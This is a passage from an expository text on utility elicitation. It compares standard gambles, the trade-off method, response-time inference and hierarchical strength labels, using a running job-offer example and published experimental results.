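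The researchers used these choices to predict which of six other laptops each person would pick. When people picked after answering the 20 questions, the probability the model gave to their pick peaked at 69 per cent, using only the first six answers. When they picked before the questions, it peaked at 56 per cent, using the first three.

None of these studies asked people to compare differences, and they measured how well answers predict other behaviour, not how completely those answers reveal R1 and R2. The peaks at three to nine questions are therefore not a limit on elicitation. But the shortest known procedure for ten consequences needs up to 106 questions, which gives people plenty of time to develop shortcuts.

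Consistency checks may not catch these shortcuts. In the study with 32 questions, people's answers to repeated questions agreed just as often late in the questionnaire as early on. Someone who starts comparing job offers by salary alone can answer every remaining question without a contradiction, and a utility function will fit those answers perfectly even though it describes only how the person feels about salaries. Li and colleagues suggest breaks, changes of format and a mixture of question types to slow the shift to shortcuts, but they did not test these measures.

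## Asking for numbers instead of comparisons

In every procedure so far, an answer does little more than pick one of two options. If the person can answer with a number, far fewer answers are enough. Once the questioner sets the utility of the best of n consequences to 1 and the worst to 0, only n − 2 utilities are unknown. With those, the questioner can work out every ranking and every comparison of differences by subtraction. For ten consequences, eight numbers replace up to 84 comparisons of differences.

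The questioner first has to find the best and worst consequences. With ten consequences, this takes at most 13 ordinal questions: five to compare them in pairs, four to find the best of the winners and four to find the worst of the losers. The numbers then give the order of the other eight. The information bound doesn't rule out so few questions, because it applies to yes/no answers, and an exact number can distinguish infinitely many possibilities.

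### The standard gamble

The usual way to get such a number is the standard gamble. For the job offers, the questioner describes a gamble that gives A with probability p and D otherwise, and asks which p would make it exactly as good as having B for certain. The gamble's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the answer is the utility of B. The job seeker answers 0.4 for B and, when asked the same question about C, 0.1.

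These two answers settle all five comparisons on the shortened list:

| Comparison | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|
| A instead of B, or B instead of C | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| A instead of B, or B instead of D | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 |
| A instead of C, or C instead of D | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 |
| B instead of C, or C instead of D | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 |
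| A instead of B, or C instead of D | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 |

They also determine choices that R1 and R2 leave open, such as whether to give up B for a 45 per cent chance of A and a 55 per cent chance of D.

Asking for numbers takes far fewer questions when there are many outcomes. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998), in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, worked on advice about prenatal tests, using a simplified model with 22 possible outcomes. A full assessment takes one number per outcome, on a scale from the woman's death to a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy, whereas even the shortened list of comparisons for 22 outcomes has 8,855 questions.

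A questioner who collects only as many numbers as there are unknowns cannot check any of them. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) raises this problem for chained standard gambles, which give one estimate for each outcome and no measure of its error.

### When people don't maximise expected utility

Baccelli and Mongin's objection to gambles also applies here. Someone who dislikes risk may want a probability higher than 0.4 before giving up B, which raises B's measured utility.

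People may also treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, use a common formula for this, in which a probability p counts as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a median γ of 0.61 for gains. With that value, the job seeker would treat a probability of 0.46 as 0.40 and one of 0.03 as 0.10, and so would answer 0.46 and 0.03. All five comparisons would still be correct, but the margin in the second row of the table would shrink from 0.2 to 0.08. If B's true utility were 0.45, the job seeker would answer 0.56, and that comparison would be wrong.

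Loss aversion makes the distortion worse. A person who thinks of B as already theirs sees D as a loss, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. If b is the utility of B, the gamble is then exactly as good as B when

w(p) × (1 − b) = λ × w(1 − p) × b,

where λ is the extra weight on losses. Tversky and Kahneman's median for λ was 2.25, and their median γ for losses was 0.69. With these values the job seeker would answer about 0.67 for B and 0.11 for C. A instead of B would then appear to gain only 0.33, against 0.56 for B instead of C and 0.67 for B instead of D. Two of the five comparisons would be wrong.

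A questioner who knows a person's γ and λ can use the same equation in reverse to turn 0.67 back into 0.4. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, recommend such corrections when the questioner can't go over the answers with the person. However, median values of γ and λ from other people may not fit this person, and measuring the person's own values takes more questions.

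### Building equal steps

The trade-off method, which Abdellaoui and his co-authors used for their gambles in francs, avoids the problem of distorted probabilities. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, asked people to imagine that they had one of two diseases, without knowing which, and had to choose between two operations. The common operation would give them 5 more years of life with the first disease and 6 with the second. The new operation would give 2 years with the first disease and Y years with the second. Each person named the Y that made the operations equally good. The researchers then replaced the 6 with that number and repeated the question until the person had given four numbers.

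If p is the probability of the second disease, the first answer implies

p × [u(Y) − u(6)] = (1 − p) × [u(5) − u(2)].

The right-hand side is the same in every round, so every step up adds the same utility, even if the questioner doesn't know p or the person consistently distorts it. In the life-years experiment, the average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. If 6 years has a utility of 0 and 31.5 years has a utility of 1, then 11.3, 17.0 and 23.1 years have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

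Midpoint questions also produce equal steps in utility. The person names a sure outcome that is as good as an even chance of the best or the worst. If the best has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, that outcome has a utility of 0.5. Two more such questions split the upper and lower halves. Unlike the trade-off method, this works only if the person gives a probability of one half a weight of one half.

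Both methods need a rich set of outcomes, because the person answers with an outcome and one with the right utility has to exist. Wakker and Deneffe used years of life and still had to exclude four people for whom no lifespan was long enough to complete the last step. The four job offers are too few even for the first midpoint question. The standard gamble avoids this problem because the person adjusts a probability instead of an outcome.

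A questioner could invent intermediate offers by raising D's salary. They would measure the utility of the extra pay with the trade-off method, then ask how much extra pay makes D as good as B and how much makes it as good as C. This adds questions and new consequences, and it fails if no salary could make up for D's drawbacks.

The trade-off method also needs one more answer than the standard gamble for the same number of utilities, and errors build up along the chain. If errors are independent and equally large, Wakker and Deneffe expect the ninth value to be off by three times as much as the first. Some people may also use a rule of thumb. In Wakker and Deneffe's two experiments, 16 of 81 people added the same amount at every step.

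### How far the methods disagree

Wakker and Deneffe also asked standard-gamble questions about the outcomes each person had named. If everyone maximised expected utility, both methods would give the same utilities.

| Utility by the trade-off method | Average by standard gamble, life years | Average by standard gamble, money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.535 | 0.358 |
| 0.50 | 0.698 | 0.563 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.793 |

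For life years, the two methods imply very different cardinal preferences. Under the trade-off method, the first two steps are equal improvements, but under the standard gamble the first is worth 0.535 and the second 0.163. The standard-gamble averages come from only 20 people for life years and 35 for money, but all six differ significantly from the trade-off values. Midpoint questions came closer to the trade-off method, putting the lifespan with a utility of 0.5 at 15.2 years on average, against 17.0 by the trade-off method. For money, the midpoint and trade-off results did not differ significantly.

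Probability weighting cannot explain all such disagreements. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, devised a test that people should pass even if they transform probabilities. The questioner uses a person's answer to one type of question to set up a question of the other type, then checks whether the new answer matches the value given in the first question.

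Bleichrodt and his co-authors ran a similar test with 65 economics students in Spain. The students compared living 13 years with moderate pain and some trouble walking to a gamble between 13 healthy years and death. They named the probability of healthy years that would make the two options equally good, and the median was 0.58. In a later session, the researchers presented the same gamble and asked how many years in the impaired state would match it. The answer should have been 13, but the median was 17. When the starting point was 24 years, the median was 27, and when it was 38 years, the median was 42.

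One suspected cause is that people give special weight to certainty. In *Lottery Equivalents*, McCord and de Neufville (1986) therefore proposed comparing gambles with other gambles. The Spanish students were asked what chance of 13 healthy years would be as good as a 35 per cent chance of 13 impaired years, with death otherwise in both cases. The median answer was 16 per cent. Dividing 0.16 by 0.35 gives the impaired state a utility of 0.46, well below the 0.58 from the standard gamble. With 38 years, the utilities were 0.49 from this method and 0.72 from the standard gamble.

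Corrections for weighting and loss aversion help, but by varying amounts. In the 2001 experiment, they removed the discrepancy between answers given as probabilities and as sure outcomes. In the 2005 study, which compared five methods, the same correction left many differences. Fitting the parameters to the students' own answers worked better. For the milder of two health states, it left three or four significant differences out of ten, down from between seven and nine.

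A fixed correction may be wrong in principle if the distortion depends on how the question is asked. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) attributes apparent probability weighting to the difficulty of comparing a gamble with a list of sure payments. Its model predicts that the pattern can reverse when people answer with a probability instead of a sure payment.

Averaging many answers may not help either. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) models people whose weighting varies at random and is equally likely to fall on either side of expected utility. A test that uses their stated values to judge whether they violate expected utility is still biased.

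### What a number costs in yes/no choices

Naming an exact probability is hard, and people usually round. If they round correctly to the nearest per cent, each utility can be off by 0.005, and a comparison involving four utilities can be off by 0.02. Any comparison with a smaller margin may come out wrong.

Chajewska and colleagues point out that it is easier to say yes or no to a gamble with a given probability than to give a number. The questioner can find the number by repeating such choices and halving the remaining range each time. This locates a utility to within 1/2^k of the full range after k choices, which is less than one per cent after seven.

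Experimenters often collect their numbers this way. Abdellaoui and colleagues first found a rough range for each amount of money, then halved it five times, with one choice each time. In their example, this narrows a range of 4,000 francs to 125. The six amounts from the gamble task therefore took 30 choices, plus the preliminary questions.

For the job offers, three choices are enough:

1. B for certain, or an even chance of A or D? The person takes the gamble, so B is below 0.5.
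2. B for certain, or a 25 per cent chance of A and otherwise D? The person takes B, so B is above 0.25.
3. C for certain, or a 12.5 per cent chance of A and otherwise D? The person takes the gamble, so C is below 0.125.

B is now known to be less than halfway up the scale and C less than half as good as B, which is enough to settle all five comparisons. The third choice goes straight to 12.5 per cent because that is half the lower limit for B. A questioner who halved C's range from the start would need two more choices, or five in total. Comparing the exchanges directly took four questions.

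The job seeker is an easy case because the smallest margin is 0.2. Suppose B were worth 0.49 and C 0.24. Getting B instead of C would then gain 0.25 and getting C instead of D 0.24, a margin of 0.01. Halving would take six choices for B and seven for C before the ranges were narrow enough to determine which gain was bigger. If C were worth exactly half as much as B, no number of choices would establish the tie, because either gain could still be bigger within the remaining ranges. A single direct comparison would settle either case, provided the person answered correctly.

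If every utility is known to within 1/2^k, the difference between two gains is known to within 4/2^k. When two gains differ by a margin δ, the questioner can be sure which is larger once 4/2^k is at most δ, which takes 2 + log2(1/δ) choices per utility, rounded up. If the smallest margin among ten consequences is 0.01, the questioner needs nine choices for each of eight utilities, or 72 in total.

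The smallest margin is likely to be much narrower than that. If the gains of the 45 exchanges were scattered at random between 0 and 1, the closest two would differ by about 0.0005 on average. That margin requires 13 choices per utility, or 104 altogether. Adding the 13 questions that find the best and worst consequences brings the total to 117, slightly more than the maximum of 106 for direct comparisons. A careful questioner could need fewer questions, because some utilities may require less precision than others. But no upper limit on the number of questions covers everyone, because margins can be arbitrarily small.

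In practice, the person also couldn't answer the last few choices, because by the thirteenth they would have to judge a probability to within about one part in 8,000. Chajewska and her co-authors exclude questions whose probability is likely to be too close to the person's true utility, because the answers would be unreliable.

A questioner can instead stop early and keep a range for each utility. The 2025 study of life satisfaction recorded the highest risk each person accepted and the lowest they refused. These limits are linear inequalities, so the linear program that finds inferences can use them alongside direct comparisons. In the example with B at 0.49 and C at 0.24, one gamble shows that B is below 0.5, and directly comparing the gain from C to B with the gain from D to C settles the remaining comparisons. Two questions then replace 13, as long as the person's gambles and comparisons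 reflect the same utility function.

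## Inferring preference strength from response times

The time a person takes to answer an ordinal question may show how strong the preference is. Someone who picks A over D at once but hesitates between C and D probably sees a bigger difference between A and D than between C and D. Jansen and colleagues used this idea in a procedure called time elicitation. The questioner asks only ordinal questions, times each answer and treats a faster answer as a stronger preference. Ten consequences then take 45 questions, because the same questions establish both the ranking and the order of the exchanges.

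### From times to exchanges

The questioner fills in R1 from the answers as usual and records how long the person took to give each strict preference. Pairs that the person judges equally good get a fixed time, longer than any time for a strict preference, and pairs that the person can't rank get no time.

R2 then follows from the response times. If the person chose between a and b at least as quickly as between c and d, then having a instead of b counts as at least as big an improvement as having c instead of d.

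Suppose the job seeker's time in seconds is always 1 divided by the gain in utility.

| Choice | Gain in utility | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A or D | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| A or C | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| A or B | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| B or D | 0.4 | 2.50 |
| B or C | 0.3 | 3.33 |
| C or D | 0.1 | 10.00 |

The six answers take less than 20 seconds in total, and sorting them from fastest to slowest ranks the exchanges from the biggest improvement to the smallest. For instance, the job seeker chooses between A and B faster than between B and D, so having A instead of B must be the bigger improvement.

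This works under Jansen and colleagues' Assumption 1. For any two exchanges in R1, the person must answer faster for one exactly when it is the bigger improvement, and equally fast exactly when the improvements are equal. The person must take the longest time exactly when they are indifferent between the two consequences. Proposition 1 states that, under Assumption 1, asking about every pair recovers the person's true R1 and R2. If the questioner asks about only some pairs, the result is incomplete but contains no errors.

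The proof is short because Assumption 1 is almost the same as the conclusion. It is harder to determine whether real response times satisfy this assumption.

Assumption 1 also requires that the person can compare every two exchanges in R1, because any two response times are either equal or different. Someone might rank all four offers but have no idea whether getting A instead of B is a bigger improvement than getting C instead of D. The questioner would still measure two times and record a comparison that this person never made.

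### Working out the missing times

A questioner who skips pairs by transitivity doesn't get their times. Jansen and colleagues fill the gap with Assumption 2, which requires the reciprocals of the times to add up along a chain. If the person prefers A to B and B to C, then

1/t(A, B) + 1/t(B, C) = 1/t(A, C).

If the first two times are t1 and t2, the missing time is t1 · t2/(t1 + t2). For the job offers, 1.67 and 3.33 seconds give 1.11 seconds for A or C. Combining this with the 10 seconds for C or D gives 1 second for A or D, and combining 3.33 with 10 gives 2.5 seconds for B or D. Three measured times are therefore enough to complete the table.

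Under Assumption 3, if two consequences are equally good, the person takes equally long to compare each of them with a third consequence that is better or worse than both.

Jansen and colleagues turn these rules into Algorithm 1. The questioner picks a pair whose order is still open, asks about it and times the answer. A computer then adds every ranking that follows by transitivity and works out the missing times. The process repeats until the person has ranked every remaining pair or declared it incomparable. Under the three assumptions, the person's preference system is consistent if and only if R1 is transitive (Proposition 2), and Algorithm 1 finds the true preference system under the same condition (Proposition 3).

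Algorithm 1 picks pairs at random, but a questioner could use an efficient sorting method instead. Eliciting both ordinal and cardinal preferences over ten strictly ranked consequences would then take at most 22 questions, compared with 106 when the person compares exchanges directly.

This saving is possible only because Assumption 2 already treats response time as a measured utility scale. The proof of Proposition 2 assigns the best consequence a utility of 1 and every other consequence 1 minus the reciprocal of the response time for choosing between it and the best. For the offers, this gives 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, which are the job seeker's exact utilities. Knowing R1 and R2 completely would still have left a triangle of possible values for B and C. A questioner who accepts Assumption 2 gets numerical utilities, as with the standard gamble, but without asking the person for any numbers.

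Assumption 2 can fail even when Assumption 1 holds. Suppose reading the offers and pressing a key adds three seconds to every answer. The order of the six times stays the same, so a questioner who asks about every pair still gets R2 right. But a questioner who skips the choice between B and D has to calculate its time from the 6.33 seconds for B or C and the 13 seconds for C or D. The result is 4.26 seconds, less than the 4.67 seconds measured for A or B, so the questioner wrongly concludes that having B instead of D is a bigger improvement than having A instead of B. Asking about B and D would have given a time of 5.5 seconds and led to the right conclusion.

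### Checking what the decision rests on

Jansen and colleagues defend Assumption 1 with the example of a gem trader, who can rank two very different gems by worth with the naked eye but needs special tools and more time for two that look alike. They are more cautious about Assumptions 2 and 3, which they call rather strong because both treat time as a cardinal quantity. They advise anyone who rejects the assumptions not to use response times at all.

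They also suggest a way to rely less on Assumption 2. The questioner uses the measured and computed times in a linear program to find the best decision. That decision depends on the constraints that hold with equality at the solution, so the questioner then checks these against the person's actual preferences and continues the elicitation if the person disagrees with any.

The choice between keeping B and taking an even chance of A or D depends only on whether getting A instead of B is a bigger improvement than getting B instead of D. The three extra seconds reversed this comparison, so asking the job seeker about it directly would expose the error. The assumption would then only guide which questions to ask, but the person would still have to compare some exchanges. Jansen and colleagues suggest this check for future research and did not test it.

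### Which times fit a utility function

We can partly test Assumption 1 using the response times themselves. Echenique and Saito (2017), in *Response Time and Utility*, worked out which sets of strict choices and times are consistent with some utility function and a rule that larger utility differences give shorter times. The rule can be any decreasing function, so the reciprocals of the times need not add up.

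One condition, on nested exchanges, is that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, choosing between A and C must take less time than choosing between A and B or between B and C. The general condition concerns round trips, such as from C to A to B to D and back to C. The first and last moves are gains and the other two are losses. Since the trip ends where it started, the gains and losses must cancel out.

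Suppose the person chooses between A and C faster than between B and D, and between C and D faster than between A and B. Each gain would be bigger than one of the losses, so the total could not be zero and no utility function could fit these times. Echenique and Saito prove that if the person has ranked every pair strictly, the data fit some utility function exactly when no round trip has a surplus of this kind. A computer can check this by solving a system of linear inequalities, much as in the consistency test.

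Timing all 45 pairs of ten consequences therefore provides many checks on Assumption 1 without any extra questions. The times imply an answer to each of the 990 comparisons between improvements, and the ranking determines the answer to the 450 nested ones. If the times imply a different answer from the ranking in many of those 450, Assumption 1 is false for this person.

Passing the test does not prove Assumption 1, because the times may fit a utility function that isn't the person's own. If someone's ranking happens to match the order of the salaries, response times that depend only on the difference in salary would pass every check but could still put the exchanges in the wrong order.

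Echenique and Saito also consider the opposite relation between time and utility. A person who senses how much is at stake before working out which option is better might decide quickly when little is at stake, because a mistake would matter little. Time elicitation would then reverse the whole order of the exchanges. Most experiments find that people decide more slowly when little is at stake, but they also show random variation in times, which this theory leaves out.

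### Slow answers and near-ties

The tendency for easier choices to take less time is well established. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) traces it from experiments on which of two numbers is larger to studies of favourite colours, gambles, and choices between money now and money later. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), participants also took longest to respond when a model of their choices predicted indifference.

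Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, asked whether the trend is strong enough to infer preferences from response times. They used four experiments: two on gambles, one on money now or later, and one on dividing money with a stranger. In each, they estimated each person's preferences from the choices alone, then calculated how close each question came to that person's point of indifference. Average response times peaked at indifference in all four experiments.

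In one experiment, 61 people first decided whether to accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50, and 44 refused. Those who refused faster tended to be more averse to losses, as estimated from all 30 of their choices. The rank correlation was 0.43, so the speed of one answer explained less than a fifth of the variation in rank. Among the 17 who accepted, the correlation was about as large but not statistically significant.

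Longer series of choices gave better results. Konovalov and Krajbich took the slowest tenth of each person's answers and assumed the person was indifferent on those questions. Preferences estimated this way correlated at 0.44 to 0.71 with those estimated from the choices themselves.

They concentrated on slow answers because fast answers were much less informative. Slow answers occurred almost only near indifference, but fast answers occurred at every strength of preference. This contradicts Assumption 1, under which a faster answer always means a stronger preference.

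A slow answer can also be a sign of a mistake. In the experiment that asked each question about gambles twice, people had taken a median of 2.36 seconds over choices they later reversed and 1.4 seconds over choices they later repeated. A questioner could therefore use response times to decide which answers to check, which requires a much weaker assumption than Assumption 1.

### Fast answers to weak preferences

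Some choices are easy even though little is at stake. Almost anyone choosing between offer A and the same job at one euro more a month would pick the better-paid version at once. The model by Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors therefore allows an obvious advantage to affect response times independently of the difference in utility. The gem example does not account for this effect, which can make two nearly identical options very easy to rank if one is better in the only respect in which they differ.

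Comparing two jobs with long descriptions and many differences may take minutes, even if the person ends up strongly preferring one. Reading time varies from pair to pair, so it can change the order of the response times, which a constant reading time would not. Habits also affect response times. Someone who always chooses by salary will answer quickly whenever the salaries differ clearly, whatever the hours or the commute.

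According to Konovalov and Krajbich, response times also depend on the size of the stakes and the number of questions already answered. People get faster with practice, which is a particular problem for adaptive questioning. In one of the two experiments on gambles, a program chose each question to be as informative as possible, so later questions came closer to indifference. Near-ties should slow people down while practice speeds them up, so Konovalov and Krajbich left this experiment out of their estimates based on response times. Asking questions in random order would spread the effect of practice evenly, but efficient sorting methods don't allow a random order.

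Most of the choices they studied took one to three seconds. They warn that the pattern may not extend to slower, more complex decisions, where a long response time might mean careful thought instead of near-indifference. Choosing a job is one such decision.

### Random variation in times

Even without these other influences, a person can answer the same question quickly on one occasion and slowly on another. In the model of Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors, this happens because both the choice and the response time depend on the true difference in utility plus a random error.

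In the model, the response time that corresponds to the true difference is a quantile that depends on how often the person picks the preferred option, not the mean or the median. Suppose a person answers "A or B?" a hundred times and picks A eighty times. If the errors are symmetric, the momentary difference exceeds the true one on about fifty occasions. These are the fifty fastest choices of A, so the fiftieth fastest of the eighty gives the time that corresponds to the true difference. In general, if the person picks the preferred option in a share p of the choices, the right time is the 1/(2p) quantile of the response times for that option.

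Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, applied this rule to two sets of repeated choices between gambles. They estimated how strongly a person preferred each of two gambles to a third and used these estimates to predict the choice between the two. They got 76 and 72 per cent of the choices right, while standard methods that assume a formula for utility got at most 60 and 59 per cent. An earlier application to snacks predicted 81 per cent correctly.

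These results show that response times contain information about strength of preference. But when someone prefers two gambles to the same third one, the two exchanges are nested, so the ranking alone would determine the comparison. The prediction test did not cover the comparisons that the ranking cannot determine, which are the only ones that require response times. A direct test would involve timing people's ordinal answers, asking the same people to compare the exchanges, and checking how often the two methods agree.

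The rule also requires repeated questions, which uses up much of the saving. Asking about each of 45 pairs only three times takes 135 questions, more than the 106 that are enough to elicit both parts by direct comparison.

We can estimate how often a single timing misleads by adding random variation to the job seeker's times. Suppose the times in the table are typical and the natural logarithm of each time varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two thirds of the answers then take between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical time. If each question is timed once, the chance that "A or B" takes longer than "B or D" is about 28 per cent. Getting this below 5 per cent by averaging the logarithms requires nine timings of each question, even if the variation is independent each time.

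With ten consequences, the chances are much worse. If the typical times for the 45 pairs lie between 1 and 10 seconds, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, two neighbouring times come out in the wrong order about 47 per cent of the time. The ranking would correct some of these errors, but the other close comparisons would be little more reliable than chance. The evidence therefore supports a trend across many answers, but not the exact order that Assumption 1 requires.

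Some recent work uses response times to answer questions that need only such a trend. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) gives a general theory of what response times can reveal about unobserved quantities, and applies it to whether additional income adds less and less happiness. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses survey response times to infer the preferences of groups and to measure bias in the answers.

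### Response times in preference learning

Developers who train AI models on human choices usually know which of two outputs a person preferred, but not by how much. Several studies since 2024 have tried to use response times to learn more from the same choices. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) does this for systems that choose their questions as they learn. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proves that when utility is a linear function of an option's features, the error of learning from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the utilities. If someone picks the same option almost every time, further choices reveal little about how strongly they prefer it, but their response times can still be informative.

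Both studies use versions of the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about the two options until the evidence reaches a threshold for one of them. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate v proportional to the difference in utility. If both thresholds are a distance b from the starting point and the noise has unit variance, the average decision time is (b/v) · tanh(bv).

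For strong preferences, the average time is close to b/v, so the reciprocals of the average times nearly add up, as Assumption 2 requires. Near indifference, the average levels off at b², so the reciprocals no longer add up. The formula also leaves out the time for reading and pressing a key, and single times vary widely around the average it gives.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods, including that of Jansen and colleagues, for assuming that the same relation between response time and preference strength holds everywhere. Their method ranks times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person. They tested it on simulated choices with known utilities and measured how well the learned sizes of utility differences correlated with the true ones. One of the methods they compared it with converted times into utility differences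 by a fixed formula.

| Simulated response times | Choices only | Times ranked within groups | Fixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the formula, equal speeds | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Drift-diffusion, equal speeds | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Follow the formula, speeds differ by group | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Drift-diffusion, speeds differ by group | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The fixed formula did best when it was exactly right. It gave no benefit when the times came from a drift-diffusion model, and did worse than ignoring the times when some groups were faster than others. Assumption 2 involves a different formula but carries the same risk. Time elicitation compares each person's times only with one another, so differences between people don't affect it. It can still go wrong if a person speeds up with practice or tires between sessions.

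Real response times were less helpful than the simulated ones. Kaufmann and colleagues used a data set in which 227 people compared texts written by AI models, and ranked times only among answers by the same person about texts of similar length. The times were not a useful sign of preference strength. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a better sign, and using it raised accuracy on a separate test by three percentage points over learning from choices alone. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the times were uninformative because they also included rating the strength of the preference, assessing the texts in several categories and justifying the choice.

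## Labelling the strength of each preference

A questioner who doesn't trust response times can ask how strong a preference is. This is Jansen and colleagues' second procedure, label elicitation. The person says which of two consequences is better and picks a label for how much better, from 1 for the weakest preferences to r for the strongest. An exchange with a higher label then counts as a bigger improvement than one with a lower label.

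Each question still concerns only two consequences. According to *A new approach (MACBETH) to the problem of constructing a cardinal value*, decision theorists and psychologists often criticise methods that make people compare two pairs of options at once.

### One round of labels

Suppose there are three labels, where 1 means "slightly better", 2 "clearly better" and 3 "much better". The job seeker might label the six exchanges as follows.

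| Preference | Gain in utility | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A over D | 1.0 | 3 |
| A over C | 0.9 | 3 |
| A over B | 0.6 | 2 |
| B over D | 0.4 | 2 |
| B over C | 0.3 | 1 |
| C over D | 0.1 | 1 |

Six exchanges allow 15 comparisons, and these labels settle 12 of them. For example, having A instead of B is labelled 2 and having B instead of C is labelled 1, so the first must be a bigger improvement. The other three comparisons are between exchanges with the same label, so they remain open.

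The labels add less than this suggests, because the ranking already settles many of the 15 comparisons. The labels settle three of the five comparisons on the shortened list. The other two (A over B against B over D, and B over C against C over D) have the smallest margins, so they are the ones people are most likely to get wrong.

The labels settle the most pairs of exchanges when the person uses them evenly, with two exchanges per label. If four exchanges shared one label and the other two each had their own, the labels would settle only 9 of the 15 pairs.

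A wrong label can affect several comparisons, but a slip of one step can only cause false conclusions about exchanges that should have had the same label. If the job seeker labels B over C as 2 instead of 1, it ties with A over B and B over D. The questioner can then no longer compare it with either, but doesn't conclude anything false. If the job seeker instead mislabels C over D as 2, the questioner wrongly concludes that having C instead of D is a bigger improvement than having B instead of C.

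### What the labels guarantee

The person can also give the label 0 if the two consequences are equally good, n if they can't rank them, or c if they prefer one but can't say how strongly.

Jansen and colleagues make three assumptions about how people use these labels.

- **Assumption 4:** The labels reflect the person's true ranking, so 0 always means indifference and n always means that the person has no such preference.
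- **Assumption 5:** The labels never contradict the true cardinal part. A higher label always means a bigger improvement, and c marks the exchanges that the person can't compare with others.
- **Assumption 6:** The person gives the same label to two improvements of different sizes only if they use all r labels somewhere.

The first part of Proposition 4 states that, under Assumptions 4 and 5, everything the questioner records in R1 and R2 is correct. This holds for any number of labels and any selection of pairs, but R2 will usually be incomplete when there are few labels.

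The second part states that n² + 1 labels are enough to recover R1 and R2 completely if Assumption 6 also holds and the questioner asks about every pair. There are only n² ordered pairs, so the person can't use all the labels. Assumption 6 then implies that improvements of different sizes have different labels, so the questioner can read equal labels as ties.

For ten consequences, that means 101 labels. The same argument shows that 45 are enough, because at most 45 of the ordered pairs are strict improvements. But even 45 labels would be very hard to use, because the person would have to leave room for exchanges they haven't seen yet. If they gave the first exchange the top label, they would have no higher label for a bigger one.

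Assumption 5 is also restrictive for people with incomplete preferences. It requires that an exchange labelled c can't be compared with any other, and that all other exchanges can be compared with one another. Someone might be able to compare A over B with C over D but not with B over C, and no labelling would satisfy the assumption for this person.

### Labelling the ties again

Jansen and colleagues propose a hierarchical version, Algorithm 2, to avoid long scales. After the first round, the person relabels each group of tied exchanges, using the same r labels for the differences within that group. This continues until a group has no more than r exchanges or the person leaves one of the labels unused.

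In the second round, the job seeker might give label 2 to A over D, A over B and B over C, and label 1 to the other three. Each exchange now has two labels. The questioner ranks the exchanges by their first label and uses the second to break ties. The order from biggest to smallest is 3–2, 3–1, 2–2, 2–1, 1–2, 1–1, which settles all 15 comparisons.

Assumption 7 requires the person to follow Assumptions 4 to 6 afresh within every group. Proposition 5 states that Algorithm 2 then recovers the complete preference system with two or more labels.

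However, the later rounds again ask the person the kind of question that labels were supposed to replace. When only the preferences for A over B and B over D remain in a group, giving them different labels means saying which is the bigger improvement.

The stopping rule can also fail if people avoid the ends of a scale. Suppose the job seeker never uses label 3, gives 2 to every exchange that leads to A, and gives 1 to the other three. Algorithm 2 would stop after one round and record the exchanges from D to A and from C to A as equally big improvements. This implies that C and D are equally good, although the job seeker prefers C. The consistency test would catch this contradiction, but could miss false ties between exchanges that aren't nested.

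For four offers, the hierarchical version takes 12 labels, six in each round, while sorting the offers and comparing exchanges adaptively takes at most nine questions. Even if the questioner already knows the ranking, the first round alone takes six labels, against at most four adaptive comparisons. A mixed procedure takes eight answers. After six labels, three ties remain, of which the ranking settles one and two direct comparisons settle the others.

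### How many labels ten consequences take

Proposition 5 also gives an upper bound on the number of rounds Algorithm 2 needs. With n consequences and r labels, where r is at most n², the bound is (n² − r)/(r − 1), rounded up, plus one. For ten consequences and five labels, this is 25 rounds.

That bound is too high, because it counts all 100 ordered pairs, and only the 45 strict improvements go on to later rounds. The slowest pattern that Assumption 6 allows is to give four labels to one exchange each and the fifth label to the other 41. If the person repeats this pattern, the groups have 45, 41, 37 and so on down to 5 exchanges. This takes 11 rounds and 45 + 41 + ... + 5 = 275 labels, leaving out groups with a single exchange. (Splitting the last nine exchanges differently can add three more labels, but no rounds.)

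With even splits, the first round produces five groups of nine. The second divides each group into four pairs and one single exchange, and the third separates the pairs. The three rounds take 45 + 45 + 40 = 130 labels.

| Use of the five labels | Comparisons settled in round one | Rounds | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| As even as possible | 810 of 990 | 3 | 130 |
| As uneven as possible | 170 of 990 | 11 | about 275 |

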